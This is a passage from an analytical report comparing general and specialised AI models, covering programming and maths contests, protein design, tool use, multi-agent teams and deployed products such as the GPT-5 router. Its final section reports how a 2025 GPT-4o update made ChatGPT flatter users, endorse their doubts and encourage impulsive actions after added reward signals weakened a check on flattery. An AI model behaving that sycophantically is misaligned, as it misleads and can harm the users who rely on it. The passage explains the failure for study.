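Programming contests provide evidence on the other side. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a general model with a specialised system, o1-ioi, that OpenAI had built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. To build o1-ioi, OpenAI gave the general model o1 further reinforcement learning on programming problems and added a procedure for choosing answers.

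1. Divide each problem into the subtasks that the judges score separately, and generate 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. Have the model write test inputs, and group together the programs that give the same outputs on all of them.
3. Rank the groups, using a formula tuned on problems from earlier years.
4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, starting with the hardest subtasks.

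In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Fifty programs picked at random would have averaged 156.

OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, and left out nearly all of this procedure. o3 generated 1,024 programs for each whole problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The older system had passed that threshold only when OpenAI let it submit 10,000 programs per problem.

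Results on CodeForces, a contest website with ratings similar to those in chess, show where the specialised system's gains came from.

| System | CodeForces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1 with extra training on programming | 1,807 |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 |
| Full o1-ioi system | 2,214 |
| o3 | 2,724 |

Rejecting programs that failed the public tests accounted for 285 of the 541 points that specialisation added, more than the extra training and the elaborate ranking combined. o3 had learned to do some of this checking itself. On hard problems, it often wrote a simple but slow program and compared that program's output with the output of its faster solution.

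o3 was newer and had more reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of generality. OpenAI did not report a specialised version of o3, which might have done even better. The result still shows how quickly a specialised system can become obsolete. Its builders had to divide the problems, design the ranking and tune the formula, and then a better general model made most of that work unnecessary.

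A selection procedure can still help when the best model is not available. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes one that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. This method also generates many programs, groups them by behaviour and ranks the groups. It does not change the model's weights, so builders could use it with a newer model, though they might have to tune it again.

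General models also caught up with specialised systems in mathematics. In 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which Google DeepMind had built for mathematics, scored 28 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A version of its general Gemini model scored 35 on the 2025 problems, which it read and answered in ordinary language, whereas people had translated the 2024 problems into a formal language for the specialised systems. The two scores are for different problems, and specialisation still played some part, because Google had given this version of Gemini extra training in mathematics. By 2026, Anthropic's general model Claude Mythos 5 had scored 99.8 per cent on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

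### Protein design with both kinds of model

In protein design, general models have overtaken specialised ones at some tasks but not others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that the models can design proteins using reasoning and code. One task was to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as a molecule involved in a disease. Designing a binder requires finding a shape that fits the target and a sequence of amino acids that will fold into that shape.

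According to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6.2 designed the protein shapes, then specialised models supplied the sequences and selected which candidates to make. The protein company Onava made and tested 322 candidates, of which 35 (10.9 per cent) attached to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported a rate of 19 per cent. The two rates come from separate experiments, so the comparison is only rough.

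Success also varied widely between targets, with more than half the successes coming from IL-17A. The Japanese site oaoage, in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026), lists 18 successes for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA.

On computer tests, general models often did better than specialised ones.

| Task | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed piece of structure | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
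| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting how a small molecule fits a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

An unreleased OpenAI model achieved the 43.7 per cent score, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same test. OpenAI warns that the models may have memorised some of the benchmark material.

The general models were weak at predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence, and OpenAI used specialised tools for that task when choosing which binders to make. The laboratory result came from the whole system, so nobody can tell from it how many of the 35 binders GPT-6.2 would have produced without help.

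In a second laboratory experiment, the team redesigned the binding loops of six small antibody fragments. Of 182 new sequences, 128 (70 per cent) attached to the target. This is easier than designing a binder from nothing, because most of the molecule stays the same.

### How much tools add

One way to measure the value of tools is to give a model the same test with and without them. Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. A summary page titled *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8 per cent from reasoning alone and 64.7 per cent with tools, including web search and code execution. When using tools, the model could also condense its notes every 50,000 tokens and continue for up to three million tokens, so some of the 7.9-point gain may have come from working for longer.

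Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* reports that, without tools, the next generation scored 59.0 per cent, only 2.2 points more than Mythos Preview.

Tools made far more difference on GDP.pdf, a test of 100 requests about real PDF files. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5 passed 29.8 per cent of them unaided, 72.7 per cent with software that managed its work, and 87.6 per cent with Python tools. The best earlier model, GPT-5.5, had passed 24.9 per cent unaided. Python tools therefore added about 58 points, compared with about 5 from a new generation of model. Tools probably helped more here because a program can extract exact text and numbers from a file, whereas many questions in Humanity's Last Exam depend on knowledge and reasoning that a program cannot supply.

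These results weaken one theoretical argument for specialised systems. Singh and colleagues also prove that a modular system does better than a small language model working alone when a task needs a calculation that ordinary code can do exactly but the small model cannot represent. A general model that can write and run the same code does not have that limitation.

### What specialised systems save

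Gravara and colleagues built compound systems that were slightly less accurate than single models but faster and cheaper. The table gives each compound system's score, with the single model's score in brackets.

| Task | Parts of the compound system | Score out of 100 | Time saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in drone video | Small detector for every frame, large detector for some | 25.5 (28.8) | 60% | 71% |
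| Answering questions | Router, document search, small and large language models | 91.2 (93.7) | 21% | 27% |
| School mathematics | One small language model, four tries and a majority vote | 80 (84) | 41% | 43% |

The largest savings come from the drone system, which contains no language model. It scored 3.3 points lower than the large detector, a drop of more than a tenth. The mathematics system uses a small general model that answers each question several times, and it contains no specialist.

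That small model matched the larger one's 84 per cent accuracy when it made eight tries, but probably without any saving. Four tries cost 57 per cent as much as the larger model, so eight would cost 114 per cent as much if cost rises in proportion to the number of tries. Sixteen tries lowered accuracy to 83 per cent, because frequent wrong answers began to win the vote.

Gravara and colleagues argue that a single model offers only one fixed combination of accuracy, speed and cost. This was true of the models they tested, such as GPT-4o-mini, but customers can now adjust how much effort a model puts into a task. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task on a coding test at its "high" setting and $44.70 at its maximum. It scored lower at the maximum than at the setting just below.

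A smaller model, or one with a lower price per token, does not always cost less per task either. Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, but on the same test Opus at its maximum setting cost $12.82 per task, while Fable cost $6.72 and scored nearly the same. Builders therefore have to measure the cost of a finished task, including failed attempts.

Specialised models can still save a great deal on routine jobs. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts the model's average cost at $26.54 and its average time at 44 minutes per task on a demanding set of tests, the highest cost of the 73 models it compares. Copying text from an invoice doesn't require anything close to that spending. Rosenblat mentions Docling, a family of models for extracting text from PDFs that starts at 258 million weights, and Terminus-4B, which runs commands for larger models without making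 them less capable. He chose these examples to support small models, so they show that specialised models can be the better choice, but not how often they are.

Rosenblat also writes that a large general model suits the early stages of a project, when the team is still finding out what it needs. Once the task is clear and stable, the team can train a smaller model for it and switch. Parnas's problem is having to choose boundaries before anyone knows what will change, and starting with a general model lets a team put off that choice.

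### What happens when a tool changes

Tool use gives a general model some of the benefits of modularity. In the refund example, the shop can correct a document or calculator without retraining the model. But the model's weights still determine when it calls a tool, what it sends and how it uses the reply. A new version of the model can change all three, so staff have to test the tools again even if nobody has altered them.

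A changed interface can also cause errors. In *RoTBench* (2024), Ye and colleagues garbled and swapped the names of tools and their inputs, and GPT-4's score for choosing the right tool fell from 80 to 58, while people did about as well as before. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models probably do better. Renaming a tool or rewording its description can still affect a language model, because the model relies on both to decide what the tool does. In ordinary code, a renamed function usually causes an immediate error that a programmer can find, whereas a language model may call the wrong tool and carry on.

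Wrong results are harder to notice than error messages. If the shop's calculator stops responding, the model can try again or tell the customer about the problem. If the calculator still applies a 15 per cent fee after the shop has lowered it to 10 per cent, its reply gives the model no sign of the error. The chess demonstration on Hugging Face carries a similar risk because its code replaces an illegal move with a random legal one. The game continues, but the player may see only a strange move and not the fault behind it.

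Changing one part can also require changing another, even when the interface between them stays the same. In Gravara and colleagues' question-answering system, the router sent a question to the small model only if its confidence that the question was easy passed a threshold. The system did best with five passages from the document search when the threshold was 0.9, and with 15 when it was 0.3. At the lower threshold, only the hardest questions reached the large model, and those needed more context. A team that adjusted the router would therefore have to adjust the search too, although the format of the passages had not changed. Returning more passages as a precaution would not work, because 20 passages cost more than five and gave less accurate answers.

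Gravara and colleagues describe two more unsolved maintenance problems. Models that do the same job often produce output in different formats, so replacing one can break the steps that follow. And when a compound system's accuracy falls, it is hard to find the part responsible, because an error may pass through several steps before it becomes visible. Users of a single model don't have to search for the faulty part, though they may not be able to fix the errors they find.

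The experiments, contests and protein tests all compared finished systems, so none of them measured how long people took to repair or replace a part.

Being able to replace a part also helps when a supplier withdraws a model or feature. Rosenblat notes that many makers of leading models no longer let customers fine-tune them. Anthropic once suspended all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A builder who had already tested the same prompts and tools with another company's model could have switched without having to do that testing during the interruption.

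## Experiments on dividing work among several models

Developers can also build a multi-agent system, in which several instances of a language model divide a task and exchange messages. For example, one instance might plan a report, three might research parts of it, and another might check the draft. Each instance has its own instructions and its own record of the work, so the instances have to send each other information that a single model with tools would keep in one record.

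### Errors in a chain of steps

Suppose a task takes five steps in a row, each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and any failure spoils the result. If failures are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.95^5, or 77 per cent. With twenty steps, that falls to 36 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to a single model that does every step itself. Giving each step to a different agent adds four hand-offs. If each hand-off has a 98 per cent chance of passing on everything the next agent needs, the chance of success falls to 0.95^5 × 0.98^4, or 71 per cent.

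But hand-offs are also convenient points for checking work. If a checker catches 80 per cent of faulty steps, never rejects a good one, and allows one more try, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95), or 98.8 per cent. The whole task then succeeds 87 per cent of the time, even with the hand-off losses. The checker may catch fewer than 80 per cent of faulty steps if it is a copy of the model that made the mistake, because it may make the same mistake.

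### Parallel and sequential work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organising the work:

- A single agent does everything.
- In an independent team, three agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out work to three agents, checks what they return and combines it.
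- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also message one another.

The latest version covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations (one model was no longer available for two of the sets). Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, summarised an earlier version with 180 combinations, so some figures in circulation are out of date. The table gives average success rates from the latest version.

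| Tasks | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Research on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office work with many tools | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line jobs | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

The financial result is the study's largest gain, a relative improvement of 81 per cent. The financial questions divide naturally among agents, since one can read the news, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can study its operations. A single agent has to do these tasks one after another and may not get far with any of them. Decentralised teams also did slightly better than a single agent at web research (35 per cent) and office work (66 per cent).

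In Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Finding the recipe took one instant search and every agent could already see the inventory, so the team spent much of its effort on messages about work that did not need dividing.

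The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3 per cent, which hides these large differences. The software and command-line results are less certain than the others because each model attempted only 20 problems of each kind.

Every arrangement had the same tools and prompts. Kim and colleagues say they matched the computing budgets too, but their listed settings cast doubt on this. A single agent could take 10 steps, while the three agents in a centralised team could take three steps each in up to five rounds, or 45 in total. Centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns and single agents 7.2. Some of the gain in financial analysis may therefore come from extra computation. The losses in Minecraft are more convincing, because teams did worse despite their larger allowance.

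The study suggests that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45 per cent of tasks. The evidence for this rule is weaker than the paper claims. Its term in the statistical model has a *p*-value of 0.004 in the basic analysis, but 0.105 after correcting for correlation between results from the same set of tasks. The term that remains significant after the correction shows only that systems tend to do well where a single agent does well.

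The predictive model identified the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the combinations held back for testing. But when the researchers tried three newer language models on web research, it predicted that hybrid teams would do best with each one, and they did not do best with any. The best team still outperformed a single agent with all three models, by 7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and about 40 per cent for two versions of Gemini 3.0.

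### How far errors multiply

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the transcripts, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They cannot mean that 17 times as many tasks fail, since single agents already failed at about half of them.

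For failed tasks, the relevant measure is

error ratio = team's failure rate ÷ single agent's failure rate.

Kim and colleagues estimate that teams of agents fail about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The average success rates they list give a ratio of (1 − 0.370) ÷ (1 − 0.466) = 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones. On average, a central checker removed nearly all the extra failures that came with dividing the work, but it did not make teams more reliable than a single agent.

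The checker helped most with omissions, where an agent overlooks something established earlier. These affected 8 per cent of centralised runs, compared with 16 to 25 per cent of single-agent runs. However, misunderstood messages and conflicts over who should do what affected 12 per cent of hybrid runs, which involved more communication, and 2 per cent of centralised ones.

### What goes wrong between agents

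Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected records of 1,642 complete runs from seven multi-agent frameworks that failed at 41 to 87 per cent of their tasks. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The first group, faults in the system's design, includes agents disregarding their instructions or repeating finished steps. The second, misalignment between agents, includes failing to ask for clarification and ignoring what another agent has reported. The third is missing or inadequate checks on the result. Changing one system's workflow raised its success rate by 9.4 per cent.

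Later papers sometimes misdescribe these results. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the failure rates as "in production", although the tasks were tests of coding, mathematics and general skills. They also attribute 79 per cent of the failures to specification and coordination. That figure comes from an earlier version with just over 200 traces. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares for that version as 42 per cent for specification, 37 per cent for misalignment and 21 per cent for verification.

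A single agent can also ignore its instructions or repeat a step, so a list of team failures cannot show how many a single agent would have avoided.

### The cost of coordination alone

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolated that effect with 32 kinds of puzzle that a single model can usually solve. The researchers gave each of two copies of the model half of the information and let them exchange messages. In a maze, for example, each copy saw about half of the squares, and the two had to agree on a route. As a control, one copy received both halves without having them combined. The table gives average scores out of 100 for 11 models.

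| Puzzles | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both halves | Two agents, half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes and mazes | 74.8 | 69.9 | 42.6 |
| Relationships, such as family trees | 89.7 | 86.9 | 69.7 |
| Constraints, such as meeting schedules | 86.7 | 84.1 | 73.8 |

On average, pairs scored 28 per cent lower than the single agent. One agent that had to combine the halves by itself kept 93 to 97 per cent of its score, so 80 to 86 per cent of the pairs' loss came from having to coordinate.

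Failed pairs tended to make claims that neither half supported, leave questions unasked, fail to combine their information, or accept an answer without working through it again. In one maze, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped rows and columns and listed walls that did not exist. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, which ended up in the agreed route. When Sun and colleagues added four rules to the prompt, each addressing one of these faults, pairs recovered about 38 per cent of the loss and needed fewer turns.

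Stronger models lost less from working in pairs. GPT-5 scored 99 alone and 93 as a pair, and for two other strong models, a pair of copies slightly outperformed a single copy on constraint puzzles. The loss may well be even smaller for the strongest models now available. The main reason to use a team is to save work, and splitting these puzzles saves none. But the puzzles resemble products in which separate agents have different information, such as a refund agent that has a shop's rules and a coding agent that has the shop's software.

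### Accuracy and cost

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six multi-agent designs with a single agent on 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks, running the comparison three times. Every system used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The last column of the table is derived from the other two.

| System | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Correct answers per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
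| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,700 | 32 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,000 | 27 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,000 | 7 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 33,000 | 23 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,700 | 80 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,700 | 89 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,600 | 58 |

Only EvoAgent, which revises its agents' prompts as it works, was more accurate than the single agent. Each correct answer it added took about 207,000 tokens, nearly seven times what the single agent used per correct answer. Almost two thirds of EvoAgent's gain came from one of the ten benchmarks. Three designs got far more correct answers per token than the single agent but got seven to nine more questions wrong in every hundred. Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost of an error, as in Singh and colleagues' formula.

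ChatEval's transcripts show that, on 371 school mathematics problems, discussion among the agents turned a correct first answer into a wrong one 36 times and a wrong one into a correct one only 6 times. ChatEval still scored 22 points higher than the single agent at following detailed instructions. On GAIA, a separate test of research with tools, Jarvis scored 47 per cent to the single agent's 38 and used fewer tokens, though Fu and colleagues ran that test only once.

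Other studies that match resources also find little or no average benefit from using a team. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a team of planner, executor and critic. With equal numbers of model calls, the team scored 1.5 points higher, a difference well within chance. When the team used two to three times as much computation, it only tied with the single agent. *PACE* (2026) pooled 474 comparisons from eight studies in which the single agent could make repeated attempts or had a matched budget. On average, the teams scored 0.04 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

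### Where division clearly won

Teams of agents have done much better than lone agents on some large or difficult tasks. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) gave 100 agents the same task and kept the best result. Ten separate teams of ten did better than 100 agents working alone on 10 of the 12 tasks tested, and the average gain across all 12 was 27 per cent. The gain was largest on tasks where lone agents rarely succeeded. When the task was to write a difficult proof in a form that a computer can check, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19.0.

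One team of 100 did 8 to 30 per cent worse than ten teams of ten on the four tasks where the researchers compared them. Kim and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale, where the number of turns grew much faster than the number of agents. Keeping the best of ten results requires a reliable way to score them. A proof checker can do this for proofs, but there may be nothing comparable for responses to a refund enquiry.

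In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), a manager model divided computer tasks among agents working in parallel. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the manager, the system completed 58.3 per cent of tasks, compared with 25.0 per cent for a single agent. Some of this gain may come from the strong manager, which the single agent lacked. But with up to 200 actions in total, the system also beat a single agent that could try each task eight times and stop as soon as it succeeded.

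Whether dividing work helps can depend on how the agent divides it. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) had agents build a service that runs a language model, and scored the service by its hourly income per AI chip. When the researchers required the agents to delegate, Claude Opus 5.5's income rose from $7.31 to $10.32, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09. GPT-6.1 Sol did all the work on the AI chips itself and followed a helper's advice not to attempt a major redesign. Neither model delegated when it was optional.

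Experiments on programming have had mixed results. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), agents built whole programs alone or with helpers. On one benchmark, tests checked each module separately, so modules that helpers had written in parallel began to pass early, and dividing the work could save time. At equal cost, however, a single agent did as well or better. On another benchmark, a team with equally capable helpers outperformed the single agent only after spending about four times the single agent's average cost.

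### Ordinary language as an interface

Agents usually communicate in ordinary language, so the interface between them is loose. In conventional code, a function can require a date and a price, and the program rejects anything else. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that messages between agents have no such formal types, and that their meaning can drift between exchanges without an obvious error at any step. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, also links failures in teams to communication rules that nobody has stated or formally verified. It finds, too, that agents that can do each part of a task often fail at the whole.

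Suppose the shop's refund agent tells a payment agent that "the customer is within the window, so deduct the usual fee". The message omits whether the window is fourteen or thirty days, whether the kettle was opened, and what the usual fee is. The shop could instead use a contract that requires each message to include the purchase date, the item's condition, the price, the fee and the policy version. A program can then reject a message with a missing field.

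A complete message can still contain a wrong fee, so the boundary between agents also needs a test. For example, the payment agent should refund $34 for an opened $40 kettle with a 15 per cent fee, and should refuse a request that cites the old policy. Such tests are ordinary practice in software, but they take work at every boundary. If six agents can all message each other, there are 15 pairs to test, compared with six if they all report to an orchestrator instead.

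A system of several agents needs more than tests at the boundaries between them. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues for checking the instructions each agent receives, the hand-offs and the finished result, because agents that each work as intended can still produce a bad outcome together. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists problems that arise when different owners run the agents and keep their records private, such as one agent never discovering what another can do.

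### Copies of one model

Most of these teams are copies of one general model with different instructions. The experiments therefore test division of labour more than specialisation. A "financial analyst" agent has the same weights as a "critic" agent, so an update to the model can change both.

Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams that mixed stronger and weaker models on web research. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, and decentralised ones scored 2 points higher. But the weaker models were mostly cheaper or older general models, so the results are weak evidence about teams of specialised models.

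A team of models may also outperform a single agent only because it can read more documents or make more searches. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov controlled for this by giving five arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 the same tools and prompts on 100 forecasting questions. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, no difference between any two arrangements was statistically significant.

Like the experiments on tools, these studies measure how well a system does its task. A team that is no more accurate than a single agent could still be easier to maintain. To test this, researchers could change the model or instructions of one agent in a team, count the negative flips, and record how long people take to repair them. They could then make the same change to a single agent and compare the results.

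## What deployed AI systems show

Companies that sell or use AI products have to maintain them, so their decisions are evidence about which designs they find practical. Outsiders can see what a developer releases, what it charges and which failures it admits, but rarely how it trained a model or what maintenance cost.

### The GPT-5 router

GPT-5, released in August 2025, consisted of several models, although many users took it for one. According to the system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the release, a fast model answered most questions, and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before it replies, took the harder ones. Smaller versions of both took over when a user reached the usage limit. A router chose between the models based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI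 kept training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand.

Most of this division existed before GPT-5. The system card lists a predecessor for each GPT-5 model, including GPT-4o for the fast model and o3 for the reasoning model. The router automated the choice of model, which users had previously made from a menu that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess". OpenAI also said it planned to combine the models into one in the near future.

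*GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025, Fortune) describes GPT-5's troubled launch. Users disliked losing control over which model they got, and OpenAI had to fix faulty routing and bring back GPT-4o for some paying customers. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, suspected that the router sometimes sent parts of one question to different models, which then gave contradictory answers, but he could not confirm this from outside OpenAI.

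Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, told Goldman that the design is easier to maintain because a developer can upgrade one piece at a time without disrupting the rest, and avoids the cost of retraining one giant model. That is true of the models, but less so of the router. If OpenAI improves the fast model, some questions no longer need the reasoning model, and the router has to learn to send them to the fast one.

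In December 2025, OpenAI withdrew the router from free users and those on its $5 subscription, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which relies on reporting by WIRED. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. Free and $5 users now got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they chose a reasoning model. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat. An unnamed source said the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to reply. Cost may also have mattered, since Altman had said the router raised the use of reasoning models from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent among free users, and from 7 to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers.

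None of these reasons concerns maintenance, so the withdrawal is poor evidence that routers are hard to maintain. It does illustrate a difficulty with removing parts, because the router had also been forwarding messages that showed signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them. Without the router, the fast model had to handle those messages alone. OpenAI justified the change by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety tests.

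### Merging the coding model

In March 2026, OpenAI merged its separate coding model into its main one. The new model, GPT-5.4, incorporated the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, which was only about a month old. The table gives some of OpenAI's published results, in per cent.

| Test | GPT-5.4 (merged) | GPT-5.3-Codex (coding) | GPT-5.2 (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro: repairing software | 57.7 | 56.8 | 55.6 |
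| Terminal-Bench 2.0: command-line jobs | 75.1 | 77.3 | 62.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified: operating a computer | 75.0 | 74.0 | 47.3 |
| GDPval: professional work in 44 occupations | 83.0 | 70.9 | 70.9 |
| FinanceAgent: financial analysis | 56.0 | 54.0 | 59.5 |

The merged model, GPT-5.4, roughly matched the coding model at repairing software and scored two points lower on command-line jobs. It was far better than either predecessor at professional work, but scored 3.5 points lower than GPT-5.2 on financial analysis. GPT-5.4 was also newer than both, so these figures do not isolate the effect of merging. They do show that OpenAI could merge a specialised model into a general one without losing much of the specialised ability.

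In April 2026, Romain Huet of OpenAI confirmed that there was "no separate coding line anymore" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The change may not be permanent. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5* reports that OpenAI dropped its original Codex model in 2023 in favour of general models, then revived the name in May 2025 for a coding version of o3. When GPT-5 came out, Aiden Chaoyang He, co-founder of the AI company TensorOpera, predicted that developers would alternate between routing among specialised models and consolidating them, depending on engineering costs, computing limits and business pressures.

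OpenAI said that the new version number would simplify the choice between models for people using Codex, now the name of its coding software, but did not mention maintenance. A developer with separate coding models has to train and test one for each new generation, so merging probably saves some work, though OpenAI has published no figures. OpenAI knows its own costs and still merged the models, so the extra difficulty of maintaining one model cannot have been prohibitive for it, though it might be for a smaller company.

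The merger also left other divisions in place. In the same announcement, OpenAI told readers to expect its Instant and Thinking models to develop at different speeds. OpenAI also made tools more separate from the model. Previously, a developer had to put the full description of every available tool into the prompt. GPT-5.4 can instead receive a short list of tools and look up a tool's description when needed, which resembles Parnas's information hiding. On 250 tasks with 36 collections of tools connected, this cut token use by 47 per cent with no loss of accuracy.

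Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI trained all the merged model's abilities together or trained specialists and combined them, as Morrison and colleagues did with BAR. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, told Goldman that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4 also had a router.

### Skill, size and price

The leading developers still sell several models each. Anthropic's differ in how hard a problem they can reliably handle, and in speed and price. Anthropic says in *Claude models explained* that its models do not specialise in one type of work, and that it does not recommend one for finance and another for science. The table combines the prices and uses in Anthropic's *Models overview* with those for OpenAI's two newest models in Willison (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol*.

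| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Developer's suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Demanding reasoning and long agent tasks |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | Long coding tasks and knowledge work |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | Work that needs both speed and intelligence |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | From $0.10 / $0.50 | High-volume jobs such as sorting and extracting text |
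| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | The hardest projects |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | Everyday work |

The cheaper models can often do the same kinds of work. On the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost, according to OpenAI figures in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). GPT-6.1 Terra comes closer to a specialist than OpenAI's other models, as OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* recommends it for visual reasoning, precise computer use and clear writing. But Terra is mainly a faster, cheaper option, and the same guide describes GPT-6 Astra's computer use as state-of-the-art.

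Some deployed AI systems still use separate components for different media. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model accepts text and images but produces only text. The same is true of Anthropic's current models. A product that also generates images therefore needs another component to make them. In one OpenAI demonstration, GPT-5.4 built a theme-park game and used a separate image generator for the artwork.

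Product names don't reliably indicate how many models a system uses. GPT-5 consisted of several models, while Anthropic sells a single model as both Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. Mythos is for selected organisations, and Fable, which has extra safeguards, is for everyone else. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the two were identical in version 5 except for Fable's restrictions on subjects such as security and biology.

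Dividing models by size simplifies maintenance much less than dividing them by skill. Suppose a shop sends simple refund questions to Haiku and disputes to Fable. A change to the refund window then affects both models. If both read the policy from the same document, staff can update it with one edit, but they still have to check that each model applies the new policy correctly. With a specialised refund model, they would have only one model to check.

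Developers mix large and small models to save money. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5, with Fable 5 as an adviser checking its plans and work, came within 10 per cent of Fable 5's score on a coding test for 63 per cent of the price. Yet Anthropic advises customers to start with its most capable generally available model. One of its reasons suggests that a large general model is easier to maintain, since with a small model it is harder to tell whether a failure comes from the model or from the way the customer set it up.

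### The update that made GPT-4o flattering

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI normally tests many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combines them into one updated model and evaluates it. This update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal, a score the model is trained to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

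Suppose, for example, that training scores an honest reply 10 points above a flattering one, and that each of two changes narrows the gap by 6 points. With either change alone, the honest reply leads by 4 points, so the model stays honest. With both, the flattering reply leads by 2 points, and training begins to favour it.

OpenAI tested the combined model before release. The standard tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for flattery, and the company released the model. Counting negative flips on ordinary benchmarks might also have missed the problem, since a model can flatter people and still answer factual questions correctly.

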